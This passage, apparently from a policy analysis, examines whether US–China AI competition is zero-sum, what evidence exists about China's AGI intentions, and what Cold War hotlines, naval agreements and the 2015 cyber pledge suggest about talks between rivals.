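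Suppose *K* is 100, and an agreement would cut the risk from 15% to 5% but narrow the American lead by 6. Washington would gain 10 from the lower risk and lose 6 from the smaller lead, for a net gain of 4. Beijing would gain from both changes, for a total of 16. This assumes that both governments believe the danger is real, and that neither would regard the other's destruction as compensation for its own.

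Several kinds of AI disaster could hurt both countries. Brundage argues in the Perry World House collection that neither has an interest in the other losing control of its AI, just as each would generally prefer the other's nuclear arsenal to be secure. Each may even benefit when the other protects its models from theft, because a stolen model could end up with terrorists. Fearon thinks the most worrying effect of AGI on security would be to help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which Washington and Beijing would both want to prevent. But he expects cooperation on this to be extremely difficult, because the same capabilities have so many peaceful uses.

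Relative gains also matter less when there are more states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), the political scientist Duncan Snidal found that worries about them are a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly between two states, and that the obstacle shrinks quickly as the number of states rises. Many of his colleagues thought at the time that such worries ruled out most cooperation.

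The deal in the table shows why. With ψ at 1 and only two countries, A loses 1 by accepting. Suppose there is also a third country of the same size, and each country judges itself against the average of the other two. If A and B make the deal, A gains 2 and the average of its rivals rises by 1.5, so A comes out ahead by 0.5. If A refuses and the third country takes its place, A falls behind by 2.5. With several rivals, a country can lose more by staying out of a deal than by accepting one that gives its partner a larger gain.

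Snidal's result gives little reason for optimism for now, because frontier AI is close to the two-country case. France and the United Arab Emirates are too far behind for Washington or Beijing to worry much about being left out of a deal with them. If more AI powers emerge, each may care less about what any single rival gains, but a race among more countries would also create new dangers.

### Which political system leads

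Another reason for calling the rivalry zero-sum is how China's government would use its power, more than how much power it would have. A dictatorship with AI soldiers and police might last indefinitely, and if it also led the world, it might impose its system on other countries. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. This argument could persuade people with no stake in American power, such as those in neutral countries, because they might also prefer a democracy to win.

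Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a strategy based on this idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the plan. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a coalition with a much stronger military.

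The two political systems do differ, and many people would accept some risk to avoid living under the Chinese one. But this argument applies only if people stay in control of AI, so it gives no reason to prefer an American loss of control to a Chinese one. It also assumes that the winner's political system would survive victory, although an American superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

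Amodei's strategy could also make the race more dangerous, since the leader in Armstrong's model has to take more risks when the follower is more afraid of losing. Chinese leaders who expect a choice between giving up their system and facing a superior military have good reason to think that losing would end their rule. Defending democracy may be worth the extra danger, but supporters of the strategy have to take that danger into account.

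Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review presents his later support for winning as a reversal, but the two views are compatible if he thinks the race is dangerous and losing it would be worse. That position also depends on the dominance argument. If the leader can't impose its system on a nuclear-armed rival, both systems will continue to exist and compete for influence, as they do now.

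### Who benefits from talk of a race

Some critics think the zero-sum view is popular mainly because it is useful. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to get what they want from Washington. One of the co-authors wrote Transformer's article, which is based largely on that research.

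In 2017, China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models made a similar argument in 2024. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China in every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules, and more than 30 times in total.

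Companies have also used the race to sell to the government, and the agencies that buy from them have benefited too. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which both lobbied for more spending, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up, but one official later concluded that this had been a sales pitch.

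Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic says that America must keep advanced chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that want the chips and Nvidia profits from selling them. The idea of a race can't settle which policy is right, so companies can easily use it to support whatever they already wanted. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the technology industry, calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

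None of this rules out a zero-sum rivalry, because people who benefit from a warning can still be right. Transformer accepts that some people who promote the race sincerely believe in it. Its article doesn't independently confirm the paper, because the same person worked on both. But the lobbying does show that American officials have heard about China's intentions largely from people who stood to gain from alarming them. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The remedy is to look at evidence about China from other sources.

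### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The government's AI Plus Initiative, its fullest statement of national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through different industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In its five-year plan released in March 2026, the government said China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this cautious wording doesn't commit it to any particular approach. The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people.

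The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. A state project to build AGI by training ever-larger models would need to do that, as China's project does in *AI 2027*.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. But Transformer estimates that Zhipu raised a total of around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, getting people to use AI and building it into physical machines. Some of China's best-known scientists also doubt the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest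 honour), argue that real AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

Low spending by Chinese companies is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than it looks, because it may show what they can afford rather than what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less money. If those shortages are the main reason for the low spending, more chips or a cheaper method could change the companies' plans quickly. A government that wanted to surprise its rivals also wouldn't announce a race in a five-year plan. Triolo goes beyond the public evidence when he writes that all the companies building China's most advanced models have little or no connection to the military. Outsiders can't easily check that, and Chinese law can compel the companies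 to help the state anyway.

On balance, the public evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI with modest resources, while their government cares more about using AI throughout the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and argues that people connected with the United States built and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. He is right that nobody has produced public proof of such a plan, but the lack of proof is weaker evidence about secret intentions than about open ones. Rendall and colleagues, who largely agree with him, limit their claim to how China behaves in public.

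China's intentions may also matter less than they seem to. A country that only wants useful AI could still end up just a few months behind the leader, because it can copy what works. An American government that fears a narrow gap would then worry about as much whether or not Beijing was trying to win. Intentions matter more for how much risk China would take. A country that isn't trying to be first has less reason to skip safety work and more reason to accept limits on systems it wasn't planning to build.

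The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points to how little governments were investing in frontier systems, how freely researchers moved between countries, and how many developers gave their models away. Since then, the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to explain if it believes that the first to reach AGI will rule the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. But the administration began its July 2025 AI plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance.

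That opening line had consequences in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the New America think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said it had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This shows how talk of a race can weaken the people on the other side who most want to avoid one, though one conversation doesn't prove that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy.

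### Chinese criticism of the race idea

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao objects to describing AI as a race for three reasons. First, AI development is too international for one country's gain to be simply another's loss, because supply chains, researchers and open-source software cross borders. Second, a race rewards speed, so developers become more secretive and share less about risks. Xiao's greatest concern is that calling AI a race feeds mistrust, because each government starts to see the other's precautions as hostile moves.

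The objection about speed is consistent with most of the models of AI races. The objection about international ties is weaker, since countries that depend on each other can use that dependence against each other. The United States has restricted chip exports, and by May 2025 China had responded with bans on exporting some critical minerals and rare earths, which many industries need. These ties make a complete break costly for both countries, but they don't stop either from trying to gain at the other's expense.

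Xiao also describes a danger of mistrust that is particular to AI. When an AI system fails, people may struggle to tell an accident from an attack, and they may have very little time to decide. A government convinced that its rival is racing to defeat it would be more likely to assume an attack. Both governments would therefore gain from being able to tell the difference, even if they disagreed about everything else.

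Xiao mostly blames Washington for turning AI into a security issue, and says little about China's own ambitions to lead. China would also benefit if American officials accepted the criticism and relaxed the chip controls. That is a reason for caution, as commercial interests are with American companies. But people outside China are sceptical about the race too. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a British anthology of essays against the zero-sum framing from the Bennett School of Public Policy, includes contributions from the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman and Kono Taro, a former foreign minister of Japan.

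Xiao doesn't expect the two countries to become partners or trust each other soon, and thinks they also disagree about where trust comes from. Western governments tend to think rules and openness can build it gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often see it as a precondition for cooperation. An American offer to build trust by starting with a small technical agreement may therefore seem backwards to Beijing. Xiao argues that AI is dangerous enough to justify limited cooperation anyway, as long as it aims to make miscalculation less likely and neither side has to pretend the rivalry is over.

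## How talks between rivals can lower risk, and what past cases show

Throughout the Cold War, governments that expected to remain enemies held limited talks of the kind Xiao proposes. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why they might do so. According to the Nobel Prize (2005) committee, he turned attention away from zero-sum games such as chess and showed that people in almost every real conflict also share some interests.

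Talks could serve those common interests in five ways. Governments can state their intentions, back them with sacrifices, share evidence of a common danger, warn each other in a crisis, or meet so regularly that breaking a promise would hurt them later. Each works only under certain conditions, and past talks show how often those conditions hold.

### Stating intentions

A government can announce that it will hold back if its rival does. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because the government gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because even a government that believes its rival will pause does better by racing.

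In a trust game, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the simplified example of two equal rivals, with W at 1 and C at 5, each must be about 52% confident that the other will pause before it will pause too. A few convincing words that raised a government's confidence from 45% to 60% would therefore change its decision.

Robert Aumann, who shared the Nobel Prize with Schelling, objected in 1990 that promises should not persuade anyone, even in a trust game. Suppose a government secretly plans to race. It gets −0.325 if its rival races too and 0.10 if its rival pauses, so it wants the rival to believe it will pause. It will therefore make the same promise as a sincere government, and the rival learns nothing from hearing it. In the simplified example, talking a rival into pausing is always worth 0.85 × W/2 to a government that races, however bad a catastrophe would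 be. Making defeat less frightening therefore also reduces the reward for lying, from 0.425 if W is 1 to about 0.13 if W is 0.3.

A promise to pause carries information if some governments that plan to race wouldn't make it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will pause. If a rival that planned to race would always promise to pause anyway, the estimate stays at 40% after the promise. If it would do so only half the time, the estimate rises to 57% (0.4 divided by 0.7), which is enough for a pause when C is 5. Leaders may avoid a lie that could later embarrass them in front of allies or voters, so a public promise can be more informative than a private one.

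The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin were more optimistic than Aumann that cheap talk would work. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement in a laboratory version of the trust game, and messages generally helped players reach the better outcome. But his players risked only small sums, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake may find it easier to lie.

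A reassurance seems to have helped in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese commanders feared that President Trump would attack before the American election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart and, according to Lawfare, allegedly promised, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." By Aumann's argument, this should not have reassured China, because a general planning a surprise attack might have said the same. But retired officers and scholars who met unofficially had already passed on the Chinese concerns, so Milley could address a specific fear. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much his words mattered, since no attack was coming anyway.

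### Costly signals

Actions can be more convincing than promises if a hostile state would find them too risky to imitate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that a trustworthy state can use costly signals to create that belief in a suspicious rival, if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed this argument in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

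The simplified example shows why a costly sacrifice might convince a rival. Suppose one government fears a catastrophe (C = 5) and would pause if its rival did, while another fears it much less (C = 1) and plans to race regardless. In both cases, the rival will race unless it is convinced that the government will pause. Being believed raises the fearful government's payoff from −0.325 in a mutual race to 0.50 in a mutual pause, a gain of 0.825. The government that plans to race gains only 0.425, going from 0.275 to 0.70. A sacrifice that lowers a government's payoff by 0.6 is therefore worthwhile only for the fearful one, so a rival that sees it has good reason to believe the sender.

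In this example, such a sacrifice exists whenever the sender would prefer to keep a mutual pause, but in practice it may be hard to find. A country that can't buy advanced chips gives up little by promising not to build a giant data centre, so the promise doesn't show that it would keep a pause. A leading country that stopped development for a year would send a much stronger signal, but it might lose the race if it had misjudged its rival.

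Scholars of international relations disagree about how often states can find a step between those extremes. The most pessimistic think governments have to assume the worst about one another, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Others think a peaceful state can always find a signal that is risky enough to be credible but not too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory players and reported strong support for it, though the players didn't have to persuade suspicious voters or generals.

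*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies a theory of reassurance to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have done that. But the Soviet economy was in trouble and Gorbachev also had reasons to save money, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed.

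A signal can also fail because the audience doesn't want to believe it. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of its friendly ones. If officials react the same way, one new restriction could undo several concessions.

### Sharing evidence of danger

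Two governments can also race because they disagree about the danger, or because neither knows that the other is afraid. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023) separates three problems that people often treat as one. Mistrust is doubt about what a rival wants or can do, misperception is a mistaken view of what it has done, and misunderstanding is doubt about what it believes. Examining evidence together can reduce misunderstanding, because each government then knows what the other has seen.

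The possible benefit is large. In the simplified example, raising both sides' estimate of C from 5 to 10 roughly halves the confidence each needs to pause. If Washington alone feared a catastrophe that much, evidence that raised Beijing's estimate from 1 to 5 would turn a race that was otherwise certain into a trust game, while presenting the same evidence only in Washington would achieve nothing.

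A government that wants to overtake its rival has a reason to frighten it. If the United States reported that a model had deceived its developers, officials in Beijing might suspect an attempt to talk China out of competing, and officials in Washington might suspect the same of a Chinese report. Evidence is more persuasive if the other side can reproduce it on its own systems, but that requires sharing some technical detail, which might also help the other side build better models. A demonstration can also make the race more dangerous if it reveals how close a country is to winning.

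Even convincing evidence may not lead to restraint. A government could blame the danger on its rival's carelessness and hurry to finish first, or it could learn how to fix the particular fault and continue at the same speed. Of the five ways talks could help, this one has the least support from the cases below. The two superpowers did come to share a fear of accidental nuclear war, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did more than any briefing to make them feel it.

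### Crisis communication and the Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through very slow channels. Soviet embassy staff in Washington handed their telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would go straight to the Western Union office. Khrushchev once replied over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. The two governments opened a direct line on 30 August 1963, five years after Schelling suggested one. The line carried text, so each side had time to read a message carefully before answering.

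A warning line requires less common interest than a promise to stop racing. Both governments have to want to avoid a war over an accident, but they don't have to trust each other in general or want to slow down. The message also has to reach someone who can act on it in time.

A warning can be believable even between enemies, because an attacker rarely announces an attack. Suppose a country's power grid fails, and its government thinks it equally likely that a rival attacked the grid or caused the failure by accident. If the rival would call promptly after 80% of accidents, and would call with a false story after 10% of attacks, a call lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 11%. Silence raises it to 82%. Setting up a hotline can therefore make matters worse if one side expects prompt calls and the other doesn't make them.

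*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow went on to use their hotline dozens of times. *Call Me Maybe*, a review of hotlines written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, classifies every message the two governments sent over it during the Six-Day War of 1967. About 86% were attempts to manage the crisis, about 5% were threats, and the rest were mixed or unclear. In 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the line "invaluable in major crises".

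In the most impressive example, on 28 December 1984, a Soviet missile launched by mistake appeared to be heading for Hamburg, and Moscow reportedly used the hotline to tell Washington before the missile crashed in Finland. Little evidence about the case survives. Neither side is known to have used the line during Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet officials apparently mistook for preparations for an attack. India and Pakistan reportedly did not use their own hotline in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and Pakistan prepared to retaliate.

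Neither government has published a full list of the hotline's uses, and officials may be more willing to declassify successes than failures. Historians also can't compare the Cold War with one that had no hotline. Relations improved after 1962, which could explain both why the two governments agreed to a hotline and why later crises ended peacefully. *Call Me Maybe* concludes that the effect is highly uncertain, but that the case for a hotline is strong in theory because preventing or limiting even one nuclear war would justify maintaining one through decades of disuse. But existing hotlines may not survive the start of a nuclear war.

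The US channel to Moscow has stayed open even when relations were at their worst. In February 2023, while Russia was at war in Ukraine, the White House told the Kremlin about President Biden's secret trip to Kyiv hours before he left, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023).

### Repeated contact and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

A one-time promise is easy to break, but rivals that expect to deal with each other for years have to weigh what they would gain by cheating now against the cooperation they would lose later. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 10 and cooperation is worth 2 a year. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cooperation would otherwise have lasted less than five years. The two sides don't have to like each other, but each has to notice when the other cheats, and neither can believe it is about to win for good. A government that expected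 superintelligence to settle the rivalry in two years would value future cooperation at only 4, so it would cheat.

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other deliberately, and aircraft from both countries staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. It banned simulated attacks and required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals and avoid shining lights at the bridge of a passing ship. The navies met constantly at sea, and no single encounter was decisive. Captains could see at once whether the other side was complying, and delegations from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

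Incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of their Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. He takes the figures from an article by a retired admiral, so they are a rough guide. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop over the agreement's first decade. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident between them.

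Relations between the two countries were improving when they signed the agreement, and that alone might have reduced incidents. But this explanation fits the later record less well, because the meetings continued after relations had collapsed. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the landing ship *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to complain about violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow treat the agreement as broken. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but refused the lavish social events. Their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy hadn't invaded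 Afghanistan.

In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Americans had raised patterns of harassment at these meetings "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Later that year, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The Americans protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped.

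The agreement had limits. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships that had sailed close to the Crimean coast, where the two governments disagreed about the law. An Air University review of Winkler's book notes that the navies cooperated partly because of the tension between their countries. Both navies had crews at risk every week and did not want a captain to start a war.

American and Chinese officials borrowed from this model in their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they kept the annual meetings and the confidentiality but left out the special signals that American and Soviet ships used. The two countries also disagree about whether foreign militaries may gather intelligence near China's coast. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The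 Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for eleven days.

Pedrozo, who had worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposed going further and copying the Soviet agreement in full. He pointed out that fishing boats, cargo ships and law-enforcement vessels do much of the harassing, and that rules for navies wouldn't cover them. In March 2009, two cargo ships forced the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* to make an emergency stop. He also thought China's navy was too weak for the United States to treat as an equal. That argument is weaker now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and now has three. His point about civilian ships still matters, and it has a parallel in AI, where a promise between governments may do little if companies remain free to take the risks.

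### The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else to do it. The agreement did not ban ordinary spying. Private security companies were already counting break-ins, so there was a rare chance to check a Chinese promise about technology against numbers.

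FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them on American networks, by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for it. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives figures for three months:

| Month | Break-ins by suspected Chinese groups | Time from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | more than 70 | 17 months before |
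| July 2015 | 40 | 2 months before |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | 8 months after |

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that this spying had fallen 90% in two years, and American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing seemed to be keeping its word. But nearly half of the fall between April 2014 and May 2016 came before the agreement. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and thinks a further drop just before Xi's visit may have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity.

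American pressure may also explain the decline in Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial cyber-espionage. John Carlin, who led the department's work on the problem, pointed to that case when he discussed the decline in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Shortly before Xi's visit in 2015, newspapers also reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Beijing may therefore have decided to curb the hacking under threat, before Xi made his promise.

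Chinese domestic politics could also explain the drop in break-ins. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for their own profit. He had reason to do both regardless of what Washington wanted. FireEye saw fewer break-ins across the United States and 25 other countries taken together, which is as consistent with a change inside China as with American pressure. The company thinks several causes contributed and calls the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes".

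A falling count also doesn't prove that Chinese groups stole less. FireEye could see only part of the internet, mostly its customers' networks, and a more disciplined hacking force would be harder to detect. Lawfare noted that the report showing the decline also lists recent break-ins at American technology companies, a healthcare organisation and chip makers. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. A FireEye analyst quoted in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) said China was "recalculating" how to use cyber-espionage and hadn't given it up. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was publicly saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

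The promise probably helped for a while, combined with indictments and a threat of sanctions. It gave Xi a respectable way to do something that was already becoming attractive. This case is much weaker evidence that a promise alone can restrain a government that wants to break it, or that the effect will last once relations get worse.

### American calls that Beijing didn't answer

Washington and Beijing have had a secure line between their presidents since 1998 and agreed on a defence telephone link in February 2008. They added video calls in 2015 and a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland list what happened when American officials tried to reach the Chinese side in a crisis, on these lines or by other means:

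| Year | Crisis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombs China's embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days, and China suspends military contacts |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American plane collide near Hainan | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship confirms that it has received radio messages, then ignores them |
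| 2020 | China fears an attack before the American election | Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declines the call |

China suspended the military hotline after Pelosi's visit, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023. China's defence ministry refused a conversation in 2023, saying that Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" for one. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that the difficulty of reaching China's military in a crisis was "really dangerous" (Fortune, 2023).

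Officials in Beijing tend to see these hotlines differently, suspecting that a reliable way to calm a crisis would encourage the United States to send ships and planes closer to China, because doing so would seem less risky. They may also refuse calls deliberately. In Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, Wang Xue of Nanjing University explains that China delays communication "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure". Some Chinese strategists go further and treat a crisis as a chance to gain something, so they would consider it a mistake to calm one quickly.

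The Chinese system also makes quick answers difficult. Arranging a call requires several stages of approval, with a 48-hour window for a response. The defence minister, whom the Pentagon usually calls, doesn't sit on the commission that commands the armed forces. Junior officers risk accusations of foreign influence if they speak to Americans without permission. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, has suggested a text line that would let the recipient confirm it had read a message without having to reply. A duty officer in Beijing could then reassure Washington before the leadership had decided what to say.

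China does maintain some hotlines, including at least six along its disputed border with India, where local commanders can talk immediately without the 48-hour procedure. Soldiers had already clashed there, and both armies could see how a small fight might grow. Similarly, the 2020 call succeeded when Chinese leaders believed an attack might be close and wanted to hear from Washington. The Jamestown Foundation therefore suggests reading an unanswered call as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate danger of escalation.

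If that is right, a hotline works when both sides fear the same thing, and the record of 1999 to 2023 is less hopeless than it looks. But relying on this interpretation is risky. An American president who got no answer after a cyberattack would have to decide whether Beijing was calm, angry or preparing another attack. An accident with an AI system might also spread well within 48 hours.

Military contacts have improved recently. Global Times' *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting* (2026) reports that the Chinese commander responsible for operations around Taiwan met his American counterpart at a conference in Canada that ended on 2 September 2026, the first in-person meeting between holders of those posts since the break in 2022. On 2 and 3 November, officials discussed crisis communication in Washington. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop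 crisis communication* calls this the working group's first meeting, while *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, calls it the fourth. The higher count is more plausible because the two countries set up such a group in 2020. The crisis lines haven't been tested in a serious crisis since they reopened, so nobody knows whether Beijing would now answer.

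### The case against relying on talks

Sceptics argue that talks often serve purposes other than reducing risk, such as delay. American officials proposed a defence telephone link in the early 2000s and waited until 2008 for an agreement. China and its neighbours have negotiated over a code of conduct in the South China Sea for years without finishing it. If the United States put off new chip controls to keep AI talks going, China would have a reason to keep talking without agreeing to anything. An American government could also use talks to stall, calming its critics while its companies pushed ahead.

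Talks can also give leaders a false sense of security. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new military channels after meeting China's defence minister in the autumn of 2025, Freeman and McFarland called it a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect. They warn American officials against treating China's willingness to negotiate as proof that it wants quick communication in a crisis. A president who counted on a hotline might take a risk he would otherwise avoid, which is what Chinese critics of hotlines say they fear.

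Talks can also help each side gather intelligence. A delegation that asks detailed questions about one kind of AI failure may reveal that its own country's systems have had the same problem. The weaker side usually has more to lose from openness, because secrecy helps hide its weakness. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argues that Beijing prioritizes secrecy and its ability to retaliate, and that both conflict with American ideas about arms control. Keeping talks small and narrow limits what either side can learn, but also what the talks can achieve.

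The best-supported objection is that governments cut off talks when they need them most. China did so in 1999 and 2022, partly because suspension works as a punishment. If Washington wants the meetings more than Beijing does, Beijing can demand concessions for resuming them. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that China has prioritized crisis management only where it fears a direct conventional clash with the American military, and that elsewhere, including in disputes between coast guards, it willingly uses the risk of escalation to pressure others. A government that benefits from a rival's fear would lose some of that advantage if warning systems became more reliable.

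These objections are good reasons not to make large concessions to get talks or to depend on them, but they are weaker reasons not to talk at all, because avoiding talks has also failed to prevent fighting. In 1950 China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. The US government never asked whether it should take the warning seriously, and its troops were soon fighting a large Chinese army.

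The two governments began regular talks a few years later, even though neither recognised the other. By some counts President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times, yet the talks carried on quietly until Henry Kissinger visited Beijing in 1971. Many of the meetings were reportedly little more than organised shouting matches. Freeman and McFarland write that the talks are nevertheless credited with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments, and suggest that low-profile meetings could do the same today. Governments also gain less by cancelling a meeting that gets little publicity, because few people would notice.

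## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since May 2024, with long gaps between meetings. Most of what the public knows about these talks comes from readouts, the summaries each government writes of the same meeting. A promise that appears in both readouts is hard for either side to deny later. If it appears in only one, or if an official only mentions it on television, the other government can say it never agreed.

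### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. But a diplomat led the Chinese one. Yang Tao managed relations with Washington as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and he brought officials from the science and industry ministries.

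The readouts differed in much the same way. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint text. They held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025, so the talks couldn't do what yearly meetings had done for the American and Soviet navies.

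The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations, where less was at stake. In March 2024 China co-sponsored a non-binding American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one, also non-binding, on helping poorer countries use AI.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, agreeing that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' readouts recorded this. China had suspended arms-control talks with Washington four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it was notable that Xi agreed to anything on nuclear weapons.

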